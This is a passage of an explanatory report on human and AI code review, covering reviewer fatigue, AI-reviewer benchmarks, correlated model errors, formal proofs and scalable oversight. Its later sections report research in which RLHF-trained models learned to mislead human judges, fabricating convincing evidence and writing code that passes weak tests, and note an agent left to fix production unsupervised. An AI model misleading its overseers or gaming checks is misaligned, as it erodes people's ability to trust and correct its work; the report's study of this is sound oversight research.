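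Reviewers' scepticism may not offset the effect of polished AI output for long, because in the theory polish also gradually reduces scepticism. Scepticism rises again when reviewers see an AI produce different results from one run to the next. This suggests that if agents become more consistent, reviewers will have fewer reminders to be suspicious, even if the remaining mistakes are serious.

The theory also contains a feedback loop. Reviewers learn how a system works by reading changes closely, and they need that knowledge to judge the next change. Shallow review therefore adds to comprehension debt, which makes later reviews less effective. Programmers who write less code may also lose some of the skill that reviewing requires.

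A loop like this can level off before review collapses. Suppose a heavier workload lowers the share of defects that reviewers catch by 10 percentage points, and each loss causes a further loss half as large because reviewers understand less. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20 points. If each loss instead causes another g times as large, the total is 10 / (1 − g) for any g below 1. If g is 1 or more, review keeps getting worse until reviewers catch no defects. The theory gives the direction of the loop but no estimate of g.

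The theory also predicts that reviewers who concentrate on high-level design build up comprehension debt even if they pay close attention, because they no longer learn how the code works line by line. In the survey by Murphy-Hill and co-authors, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards high-level design, and 62% said review felt less like mentoring. But respondents were divided on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code (43% agreed and 38% disagreed), so the predicted loss is not yet clear even in their own perceptions.

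The theory remains untested. Agarwal and colleagues sometimes began with a relationship they already suspected, then searched the labelled quotations for evidence for and against it. They also warn that AI may have written some of their sources and that other sources promote a product. The number of people who make a claim is weak evidence for it, since hundreds of posts may reflect hundreds of separate experiences or one widely read essay.

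### Open-source projects and the loss of a signal

Writing a clean change used to take effort, and open-source maintainers miss having that effort as a filter on contributions. The effort also showed that a contributor was serious. Economists call this a signal, an observable act that reveals a hidden quality because the act is harder for people who lack that quality.

Suppose 100 people might contribute to a project and 20 of them are serious. Without AI, 15 of the serious people and 5 of the others produce a clean change, so 75% of the submissions come from serious contributors. With AI, all 20 serious people produce one, but so do 60 of the others, and the share falls to 25%. The project gains five serious contributors, but its maintainers have to read four times as many submissions.

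Of the 239 practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 60.7% called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. One practitioner complained about changes that save the author ten minutes but take an hour of the reviewer's time. The paper also cites Baltes and colleagues' analysis of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about "AI slop", in which the burden on reviewers was one of three main themes.

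Some projects have responded with formal rules. According to the same paper, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. The paper also cites research showing that projects wanted to protect maintainers' time and have someone accountable for each change, but also to keep a way for newcomers to learn.

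A disclosure rule produces a provenance label, a notice of whether a person or an AI produced the work. The label depends on the contributor's honesty and doesn't show whether they understand the code. The surveyed reviewers wanted evidence of that understanding. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting AI output and moving on, more than half would ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before getting a review. When judging a newcomer's AI-written change, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile.

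These new signals may weaken too, since an agent can run tests and write courteous replies. Explaining a design choice in a live conversation would be harder to fake, but it takes up the maintainer time that the rules are supposed to save.

Stricter entry rules can also keep useful people out. A study by Afroz and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers may have become warier, or the contributions may have got worse. An older study cited there found that casual contributors accounted for 49% of the contributors to popular projects but less than 2% of the commits. A project that turns them away therefore loses little code at first, but it may lose some of its future maintainers.

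### Three mistakes and the checks they passed

Surveys can't show whether weaker checks have caused harm. Individual incidents can, at least when someone has established what happened.

The clearest incident comes from law. In 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and it invented several of the court decisions he cited. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca read it for style and flow but did not look up any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of them. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

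The citations had the usual form, so reading the filing more slowly would probably not have exposed the invented cases, but looking up any one of them would have. When the court later demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text from ChatGPT, and Castel described the legal analysis in one as gibberish. Careful reading should have revealed the problem at that point. The opponents who caught the error had a strong reason to look for one, which reviewers of a colleague's code seldom have.

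The second mistake contributed to one of a series of outages at Amazon. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website crashes* that four severe incidents hit the company's retail website in one week in March 2026, and that one kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal document, prepared for a meeting, had linked a pattern of incidents to "GenAI-assisted changes", and that this wording was removed before the meeting. Amazon replied publicly that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

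The human check here was the engineer's judgement about whether to follow the advice. Amazon has not published the advice, but guidance based on a real company page could easily look right. Rereading it would not have revealed that the page was old, though opening the page and checking its date might have. The engineer could also have found the same page without AI and made the same mistake. Amazon blames its systems for letting one user error spread further than it should have, so a limit on the damage might have helped more than closer reading.

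Accounts of Amazon's new rules conflict. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied this. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required two reviews and written documentation before deployment. The reset and the denial could both be accurate if the reset applied to every change, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

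Roytburg also reports that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop, which is close to what Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro recommend. No published figures show whether it worked. A second reviewer would have caught the wiki error only if they already knew the page was out of date or checked whether it was.

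An earlier Amazon incident, in December 2025, involved less human checking. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon attributed the interruption to an engineer's overly broad access permissions, and then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If the employee's account is right, nobody was reviewing the agent's work, so reading speed was not a factor.

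The third mistake is the closest to the fear about code review, but it comes from one anonymous account. A developer told Murphy-Hill and co-authors about an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after checking in the code. The interviewees explained that such changes can pass their tests and that spotting the harm takes knowledge of the wider product. More time might have helped a reviewer with that knowledge, and anyone might have noticed the fault by opening a mailbox with the new code running. The account doesn't include how long anyone spent on the review.

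### Why failures alone cannot establish a trend

The incident records that researchers count can get even basic facts wrong. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the outages to "inadequate review of AI-generated code". Amazon says the outages did not involve AI-generated code. A researcher counting the database's entries would still record a failure of human review.

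Software that people write and review can fail just as badly. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) describes seven organisations that had major outages within five days in November 2026, including Microsoft and the US aviation regulator, which grounded departures nationwide for more than four hours. He attributes all the failures to software that people had written and reviewed in the traditional way. He can't know that for every organisation, but Microsoft said AI agents played no part in its outage. It traced the problem to a bug in a July fix that had been in use for more than three months. The bug appeared only under a particular kind of load, so a reviewer could easily have missed it.

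To find out whether AI-written changes fail more often, one needs to know how common they are as well as how many failures they cause. If a is AI's share of all changes and b is its share of the changes that cause failures, then

relative risk = [b / (1 − b)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]

Suppose AI writes 40% of a company's changes. If it also accounts for 40% of the changes that cause failures, the relative risk is 1, so its changes are as risky as people's. If it accounts for 60% of those changes, its changes are 2.25 times as risky, and if it accounts for 20%, they are less than half as risky. A list of AI-related outages gives only the number of failures, and it will grow as AI writes more code even if each change becomes safer.

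Even a reliable relative risk would not show that weak review was to blame, because AI might write worse code or take on harder tasks. Hindsight also makes it harder to tell, because once people know that a citation is false or a wiki page is old, the check that would have exposed it seems obvious, even though the reviewer had hundreds of other details to consider. Incident reports also leave out the mistakes that reviewers caught.

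A better study would match each change that caused a failure with similar changes that did not, then compare who reviewed them, for how long, and whether the reviewer knew that part of the system. Few companies could do this now. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that escape review, compared with 30% who said theirs track how much AI they use.

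## Trials of replacements for reading

The formula for escaped defects applies whether or not a person reads the diff. A team can raise d, the share of defective changes that its checks catch, by having software read the changes, by requiring tests or proofs, or by sending people only the changes that most need human review. It can also try to make people think harder about the changes they still read.

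### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer receives a pull request, searches the project for related code and writes comments, much as a colleague would. A team can run it on every change, and it does not slow down after reviewing many of them.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied how programmers respond to code review comments, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, up to November 2025. Many comments proposed replacement code that the code's author could accept with a click. Projects adopted 56.5% of the replacements that people proposed and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers proposed.

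Projects adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 replacements that AI reviewers proposed and about 14,500 of the 25,673 that people proposed. To get a similar number of accepted changes, programmers had to ignore or turn down about 73,000 replacements from AI reviewers, compared with about 11,000 from people.

A suggestion can also be useful without being adopted. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that somebody had replied to. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the programmer fixed the problem differently. Nobody replied to most of the AI reviewers' comments, so the reasons for ignoring those are unknown. The AI reviewers also rarely asked questions. More than 95% of their comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. People used about 31% of their opening comments on human-written code to try to understand it, as the colleague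 in the web shop did when he asked which database the default settings pointed to.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best 2026 measurement of how many bugs AI reviewers miss. The study used 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. The projects' reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged, and people had found and fixed the other half later. Each AI reviewer got the original change, with all later history deleted and no hint that it contained a bug. It passed if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug. The table scales the results for the best model, Claude Opus 5, to 100 bugs.

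| | AI reviewer found | AI reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught (50) | 39.8 | 10.2 |
| Human reviewers missed (50) | 32.1 | 17.9 |
| All bugs (100) | 71.9 | 28.1 |

Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, at a cost of about $3 per change. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of all the bugs. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% of all the bugs, so these figures go out of date quickly.

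The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, so the table does not give d for human reviewers. It also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. The test did not penalise false alarms, although Opus 5 made about six comments per change and each change had only one known bug.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in that code were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes in training, which could not have happened with the private code.

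Changes that look correct can mislead AI reviewers too. In one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved the change. Overall, the models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about 8% of their steps running code and most of the rest reading and searching.

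Other tests give much lower scores. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 bugs that had escaped into open-source Python projects, and the best systems found about a third. Those systems ran on older models such as GPT-5.2, and some saw only the diff. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would have had little idea how many bugs it missed.

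In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report the most pessimistic result. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished pieces of code were correct. Half of the pieces were wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code. The difference is 70 points for the invented reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example, who flags 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones.

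Differences in the task probably explain much of the contrast with Yang and colleagues' results. The wrong code in Cuadron and Gupta's test came from agents that had tested it and declared it finished, so most of the easily found mistakes were already gone. Their models also had to decide whether a change was safe to merge, which is harder than finding a known bug with one of five comments. A reviewer that comments on every change will find many bugs but won't help decide which changes to merge.

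Most teams use AI reviewers alongside people, so what people do with the comments also matters. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted faults. They worked alone on some programs and started from a review by GPT-4 on others. They reported a median of 50% of the faults in both cases, although GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% on average. If they had found half of the faults GPT-4 missed, as they did unaided, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they mostly commented on lines that GPT-4 had flagged.

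A third set of reviews, which the developers believed a machine had written, listed every planted fault. These saved no time either, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the developers' behaviour resembles that of the breast-screening readers who treated unmarked images as safe. This behaviour does less harm as the tools improve, because a tool that lists 80% of the faults leaves fewer for a distracted person to miss.

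### Correlated errors

The value of a second check depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, 4% of defects (20% of 20%) get past both. If the second check misses 70% of the defects that the first one missed, 14% get past both, even though each check still misses only 20% on its own.

For two checks that each miss a share m of defects,

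share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two checks always miss the same defects. The example with 14% corresponds to an r of about 0.63.

Leading AI models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with a reference. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With Google's Gemini models included, the average correlation between models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as between Gemini models.

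A similar calculation from Yang and colleagues' figures gives a correlation of about 0.17 between human and AI misses. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. The table shows what each correlation would mean for two checks that each miss 20%.

| | Correlation | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both |
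|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| A person and an AI reviewer | 0.17 | 34% | 7% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 54% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 65% | 13% |

On these figures, a person adds more to an AI reviewer than a second AI does, provided the person catches as much as the second AI would. The comparison is rough because choosing between answers is a different task from finding bugs. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference answers, since models that are right 92% of the time would all be marked wrong where those answers are incorrect.

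Earlier research had found that models from the same company share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also share more errors, which suggests that models make more similar mistakes as they improve.

Tests on code review itself had similar results. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 combine three independent reviews into one. This raised the share of bugs found from 57% to 61% when all three came from the same model, and to 60% when they came from different models. Prompting one model to list more problems and rank them helped slightly more and cost about the same as an ordinary review.

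A smaller experiment found more benefit from mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two Claude reviews found 42.7% of them, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 64%. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

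Reviewers that edit code instead of only commenting on it can also break correct code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and Codex reviewed their own and each other's programs. Some reviews repaired a faulty draft, but others broke a correct one, for example by "cleaning up" a delicate boundary case.

### Tests and formal proof

Coding agents already test their own work, but Cuadron and Gupta found that this barely reduces the number of mistakes they overlook. They gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last, and checked every step with hidden tests that the projects' human developers had written. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. If each request had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 36% of chains would have no failure, close to the 39% that Cuadron and Gupta observed.

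The trouble came from undetected mistakes rather than agents' code in general. When all the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents did almost as well building on their own work as on human developers' work. After one undetected mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by 18 percentage points on average, partly because those requests were harder.

A very crude outside check raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more. Telling the agent once which test had failed helped about as much as giving it the bare message three times. In a test with two of the models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points. This small effect supports the earlier suggestion that reviewers have less reason to hold back an objection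 to an agent than to a colleague.

Formal verification can cover every case, while a test covers only the cases somebody thought to try. It requires a theorem, which is a precise statement about what the program does, and a proof, which is a chain of steps leading to the theorem. A small program called a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce and makes them try again. The polish of a proof therefore has no influence on whether the checker accepts it. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

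The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme case of replacing reading with computer checks. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 42,500 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work, to read it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was only 129 pages long, and according to Anthropic, mathematicians needed months to verify it.

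To trust the result, somebody has to read the theorem and the definitions it relies on, but not the 17 million lines. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The familiar formula for the function, an infinite sum, works only in a region where the function is never zero. A carelessly written theorem that covered only that region would be true and easy to prove, and the checker would accept it even though it had nothing to do with the problem.

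Mathematicians can check that a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis proves the right statement, because they agree on what the hypothesis means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presents a formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Lean's main library. People can compare the theorem in any later proof with this statement, which mathematicians wrote independently of that proof.

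Software seldom has such an agreed statement. For the web shop, a programmer might ask an agent to prove that

for every settings file, readable or not, the program starts.

The fallback to the old database satisfies this theorem perfectly, and the day's orders still go to the wrong place. A better theorem is that

whenever the program starts, it uses the database named in the settings file.

The fallback violates this theorem, but a program that never starts would satisfy it. The programmer therefore also needs a theorem that the program starts when the file is readable and complete. To write the second theorem, she has to think of the question her colleague asked when he read the diff.

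Companies can already prove narrower properties at scale. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. The proof covers every input up to a set size, but only for programs that do one thing at a time, and it does not show that the library computes the right answers.

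Freedom from memory errors means much the same thing for every library, so people do not have to define it again for each one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* extends this idea to translating proofs from one formal language to another. People define once what counts as a faithful translation, and the computer applies that definition to each case, so human effort stays constant as the work grows. This suits translation because the original provides a standard for comparison, which a new feature for a web shop would lack.

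Proof therefore lets reviewers read a short set of theorems instead of a long program, but checking that the theorems are right can be hard. An assertion is much like a small theorem, and the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment often failed to recognise wrong assertions. A company might get better results by having several people study one page of theorems than by having one person skim thousands of lines of code, but this needs testing.

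### Routing by risk

A team that can read only some of the changes has to decide which ones. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, built a model that predicts review effort as soon as an agent opens a pull request. It uses features such as the number of changed lines, the file types and the length of the description. They trained and tested it on 33,707 pull requests from AIDev, the dataset of agents' work on GitHub.

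The model predicts which pull requests will take a lot of effort, defined as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. When it flagged 20% of pull requests, those included 69% of the high-effort ones. If 20 of 100 pull requests are high-effort, it flags about 14 of them and 6 others, whereas a random choice of 20 would include about 4. Much of this success comes from size, since ranking later pull requests by the number of changed lines alone worked almost as well. However, the full model was clearly better on projects that were not in its training data.

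This could save maintainers a lot of time, but the number of comments doesn't measure danger. If a reviewer approves a disastrous change without comment, the pull request counts as low effort. The shop's fallback changes a few lines in one file and might draw a single question, so the model would probably rank it as low effort too. When Dao and colleagues examined the high-effort pull requests their model had missed, they found small changes that looked safe. They recommend separate models for subtle errors in logic.

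The size of a change is still some guide to its risk. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers are less likely to find a bug in a change that is large or mixes several kinds of file. But the reviewers also did badly on bugs that were not visible in the diff, which can occur in a change of any size.

A router that did track danger would give reviewers less code to read and a higher share of defects in what they read. Suppose 5% of changes are defective and the router puts 69% of those among the 20% that people read. About 17% of the changes they read would then be defective, so they would find defects often enough to have a reason to keep looking, unlike Wolfe's baggage searchers. If the router only tracks effort, defects might be no more common in their queue than anywhere else.

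A team can check its router by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes the router let through. If they find no serious defects in 300 changes, the true rate among such changes is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). This check won't reveal defects that the reviewers miss.

### Effort added on purpose

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 people decided which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. All three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation. But participants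 liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

A later experiment, *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), made it slightly harder to get help from an AI. The 100 participants were given 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could click to see a language model's answer. In one group, people who had outscored the model on a subject in a short quiz saw a reminder of both scores after clicking and had to click again to see the answer.

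The extra click made people ask the AI for help less often, but their answers were about as accurate as before. They also asked less often in biology, which the researchers had not intended. Nobody had seen the reminder there, so the drop was perhaps because seeing it elsewhere had lowered their opinion of the model in general. The experiment measured how often people consulted the AI, not how carefully they checked its answers.

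Permission prompts in Claude Code are also deliberate obstacles, and most of Anthropic's testers clicked straight through them. Clicking requires no understanding, so people can learn to do it automatically.

A question about the code is harder to answer without thinking. Before approving the shop's change, for instance, the colleague might have to write down what happens if the settings file is missing. "The program uses the defaults" would show that he had read the diff, and "it writes orders to the database at this address" would show that he had understood the consequence. Rozenblit and Keil's work on explanations is indirect evidence that such questions could help. A proper trial would have to measure whether reviewers catch more planted defects, and whether they still do after a few months.

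The time required is easier to estimate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer made about 44 pull requests a month. If each one required five minutes of written explanation, that would take nearly four hours per developer per month. People would also be tempted to let an AI write the answers, which would make it look as if someone understood the changes when nobody did. Asking only about consequential changes would reduce both problems, but the team would then need a router that can recognise them.

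Tufano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a simpler form of forcing in which reviewers see the AI's review only after submitting their own comments. This would stop the AI's comments from steering the reviewer's attention. It can't make anyone read carefully, though, and reviewers who know that an AI review will follow may leave the work to the AI.

### The case for not reading code

If automated checks keep improving, people might stop reading code altogether. Engineers call this a "lights-off" software factory, after factories that run in the dark because nobody works in them. Monperrus comes close to recommending it, though he would keep people involved in risky changes.

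The strongest argument for replacing human reading is that it finds fewer additional bugs once an AI has reviewed everything. In Yang and colleagues' data, human reviewers caught 50 of every 100 bugs, but the best AI reviewer had missed only 10 of those 50. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a bug and that a review takes 40 minutes, the rough figure for Google. Without an AI reviewer, people find one bug for every 40 changes they read, which takes about 27 hours. With one, they find one additional bug for about every 196 changes, which takes 131 hours. A company might reasonably prefer to spend that time on better tests or on making bad changes quick to undo.

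The calculation uses the benchmark's artificial even split between bugs that people caught and bugs they missed, and it treats all bugs alike. Spending 131 hours may be worthwhile for a bug that misdirects a day's orders. The result would also be different for private code, where AI reviewers found far fewer bugs. Human reviewers were better than AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, a problem that causes little trouble at first. The calculation also leaves out what reviewers learn about the system, which Houck considers a main purpose of review.

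People can also check a program without reading its code. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each feature before asking for the next one, because anyone can notice that something is wrong without knowing why. The outside check in their experiment was more reliable than a user's own trial, since it caught every hidden-test failure. A person trying the web shop would see it open normally and might not notice for hours that orders were going to the wrong database.

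Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports lights-off operation only for narrow, low-stakes changes, and that an accountable person should keep the final decision on the rest. People had found every bug in their benchmark, half of them through code review. A company that stopped reading code would lose that source of evidence. To check whether its AI reviewers were still working, it would have to plant bugs or wait for users to report them.

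## What this means for supervising more capable AI

The people who train AI models also judge work they may not fully understand. When they wrongly approve a model's answer, training makes similar answers more likely, so their mistake can spread further than that of a programmer who wrongly approves one change to the web shop.

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to let people supervise AI work that they cannot fully check unaided. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the term goes back to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on training AI with limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills" that a task requires. Most of this research concerns work that is too difficult for people to judge.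 Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of work to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does, which fits the records from code review.

### How training can reward looking right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models on people's judgments. A model writes answers, and people rate them or pick the better of two. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If people mistake a wrong answer for a correct one, the procedure rewards it as if it were correct.

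A simplified example shows what this does to review. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 40% are obviously wrong and 10% are subtly wrong. People approve all of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the subtly wrong ones. Each round of training makes every type of answer more or less common according to how often people approved it:

new share = old share × approval rate for that type ÷ overall approval rate

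| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 81% | 88% |
| Obviously wrong | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Subtly wrong | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Share of wrong answers that people catch | 76% | 43% | 24% |
| Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers | 12 | 11 | 9 |

Training reduces the model's wrong answers from 50 per 100 to 12, but the number of wrong answers that people approve falls only from 12 to 9. The people judging the model are exactly as careful as before, yet they now catch only 24% of its wrong answers because training has removed the errors they could already see.

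On a problem the model cannot solve, training can only replace obvious errors with subtle ones. If 80% of its wrong answers to such a problem are obvious at first, people approve 24% of all the wrong answers. After one round of training, they approve 57%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people. In one task, a model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows how often they approved the model's answers to problems that both versions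 got wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model based on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers overall, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. When answering questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

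The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so careless reading does not explain the result for programs. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' account of fruitless reading.

The trained model's programs were less tidy, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students gave up on following them and relied on tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its faults were easier to spot. A program can therefore look right to a reviewer without being polished, and experiments that vary only polish would miss this.

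For programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, not on human ratings. They did this because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. This gives some support to Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro's suspicion that training rewards agents for getting past the obstacle. It also suggests that any incomplete check can have this effect, whether a person or a computer applies it. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

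The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date. Later studies, such as Cuadron and Gupta's test of AI reviewers, have used misleading output without varying the training that produced it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read the text of AI sessions and tried to tell whether the AI had followed instructions about how to do a task. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 responses in which it had followed them. The study is small, but it suggests that suspicion alone does not help people who can see only what the AI wrote.

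### Honest mistakes and selected errors

These results make it useful to distinguish honest mistakes from selected errors, which remain because training or testing has removed the more visible ones. A programmer who mistypes an address makes an honest mistake, which is as likely to be obvious as not. Selected errors are more likely to pass review, whether or not the AI intends them to.

Selection can also happen after training. An agent that edits its code until the tests pass leaves behind only errors that the tests can't detect. A programmer who keeps asking for new versions until one looks right is selecting for errors that she can't see.

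How much it helps to read a change therefore depends on which check was used to select it. The web shop's fallback to its old database passed the tests because they checked only whether the program started. The colleague caught it because he checked something else. But if a company trained its agent on which changes he approved, the agent would gradually make fewer of the mistakes he notices, and his approval would become weaker evidence that a change is sound. It would make sense for the company to keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training, so that it has a check the agent hasn't been trained to pass.

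### Critic models

A critic model reads another model's work and points out flaws. A person then checks these criticisms and decides whether to accept the work. This approach relies on flaws often being easier to confirm than to find. If a critic wrote that the shop's default settings point to an old database, the colleague could confirm this in a minute, even if he would never have thought to look.

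In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as a reviewer would, then trained a critic on these examples. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false reports.

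Critics have since become ordinary products, as AI code reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best of these found most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Anthropic runs a Claude reviewer on every proposed change to its own code, and says it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is a substantial gain, because the company's usual checks had missed all of those bugs, but the figure doesn't account for false alarms.

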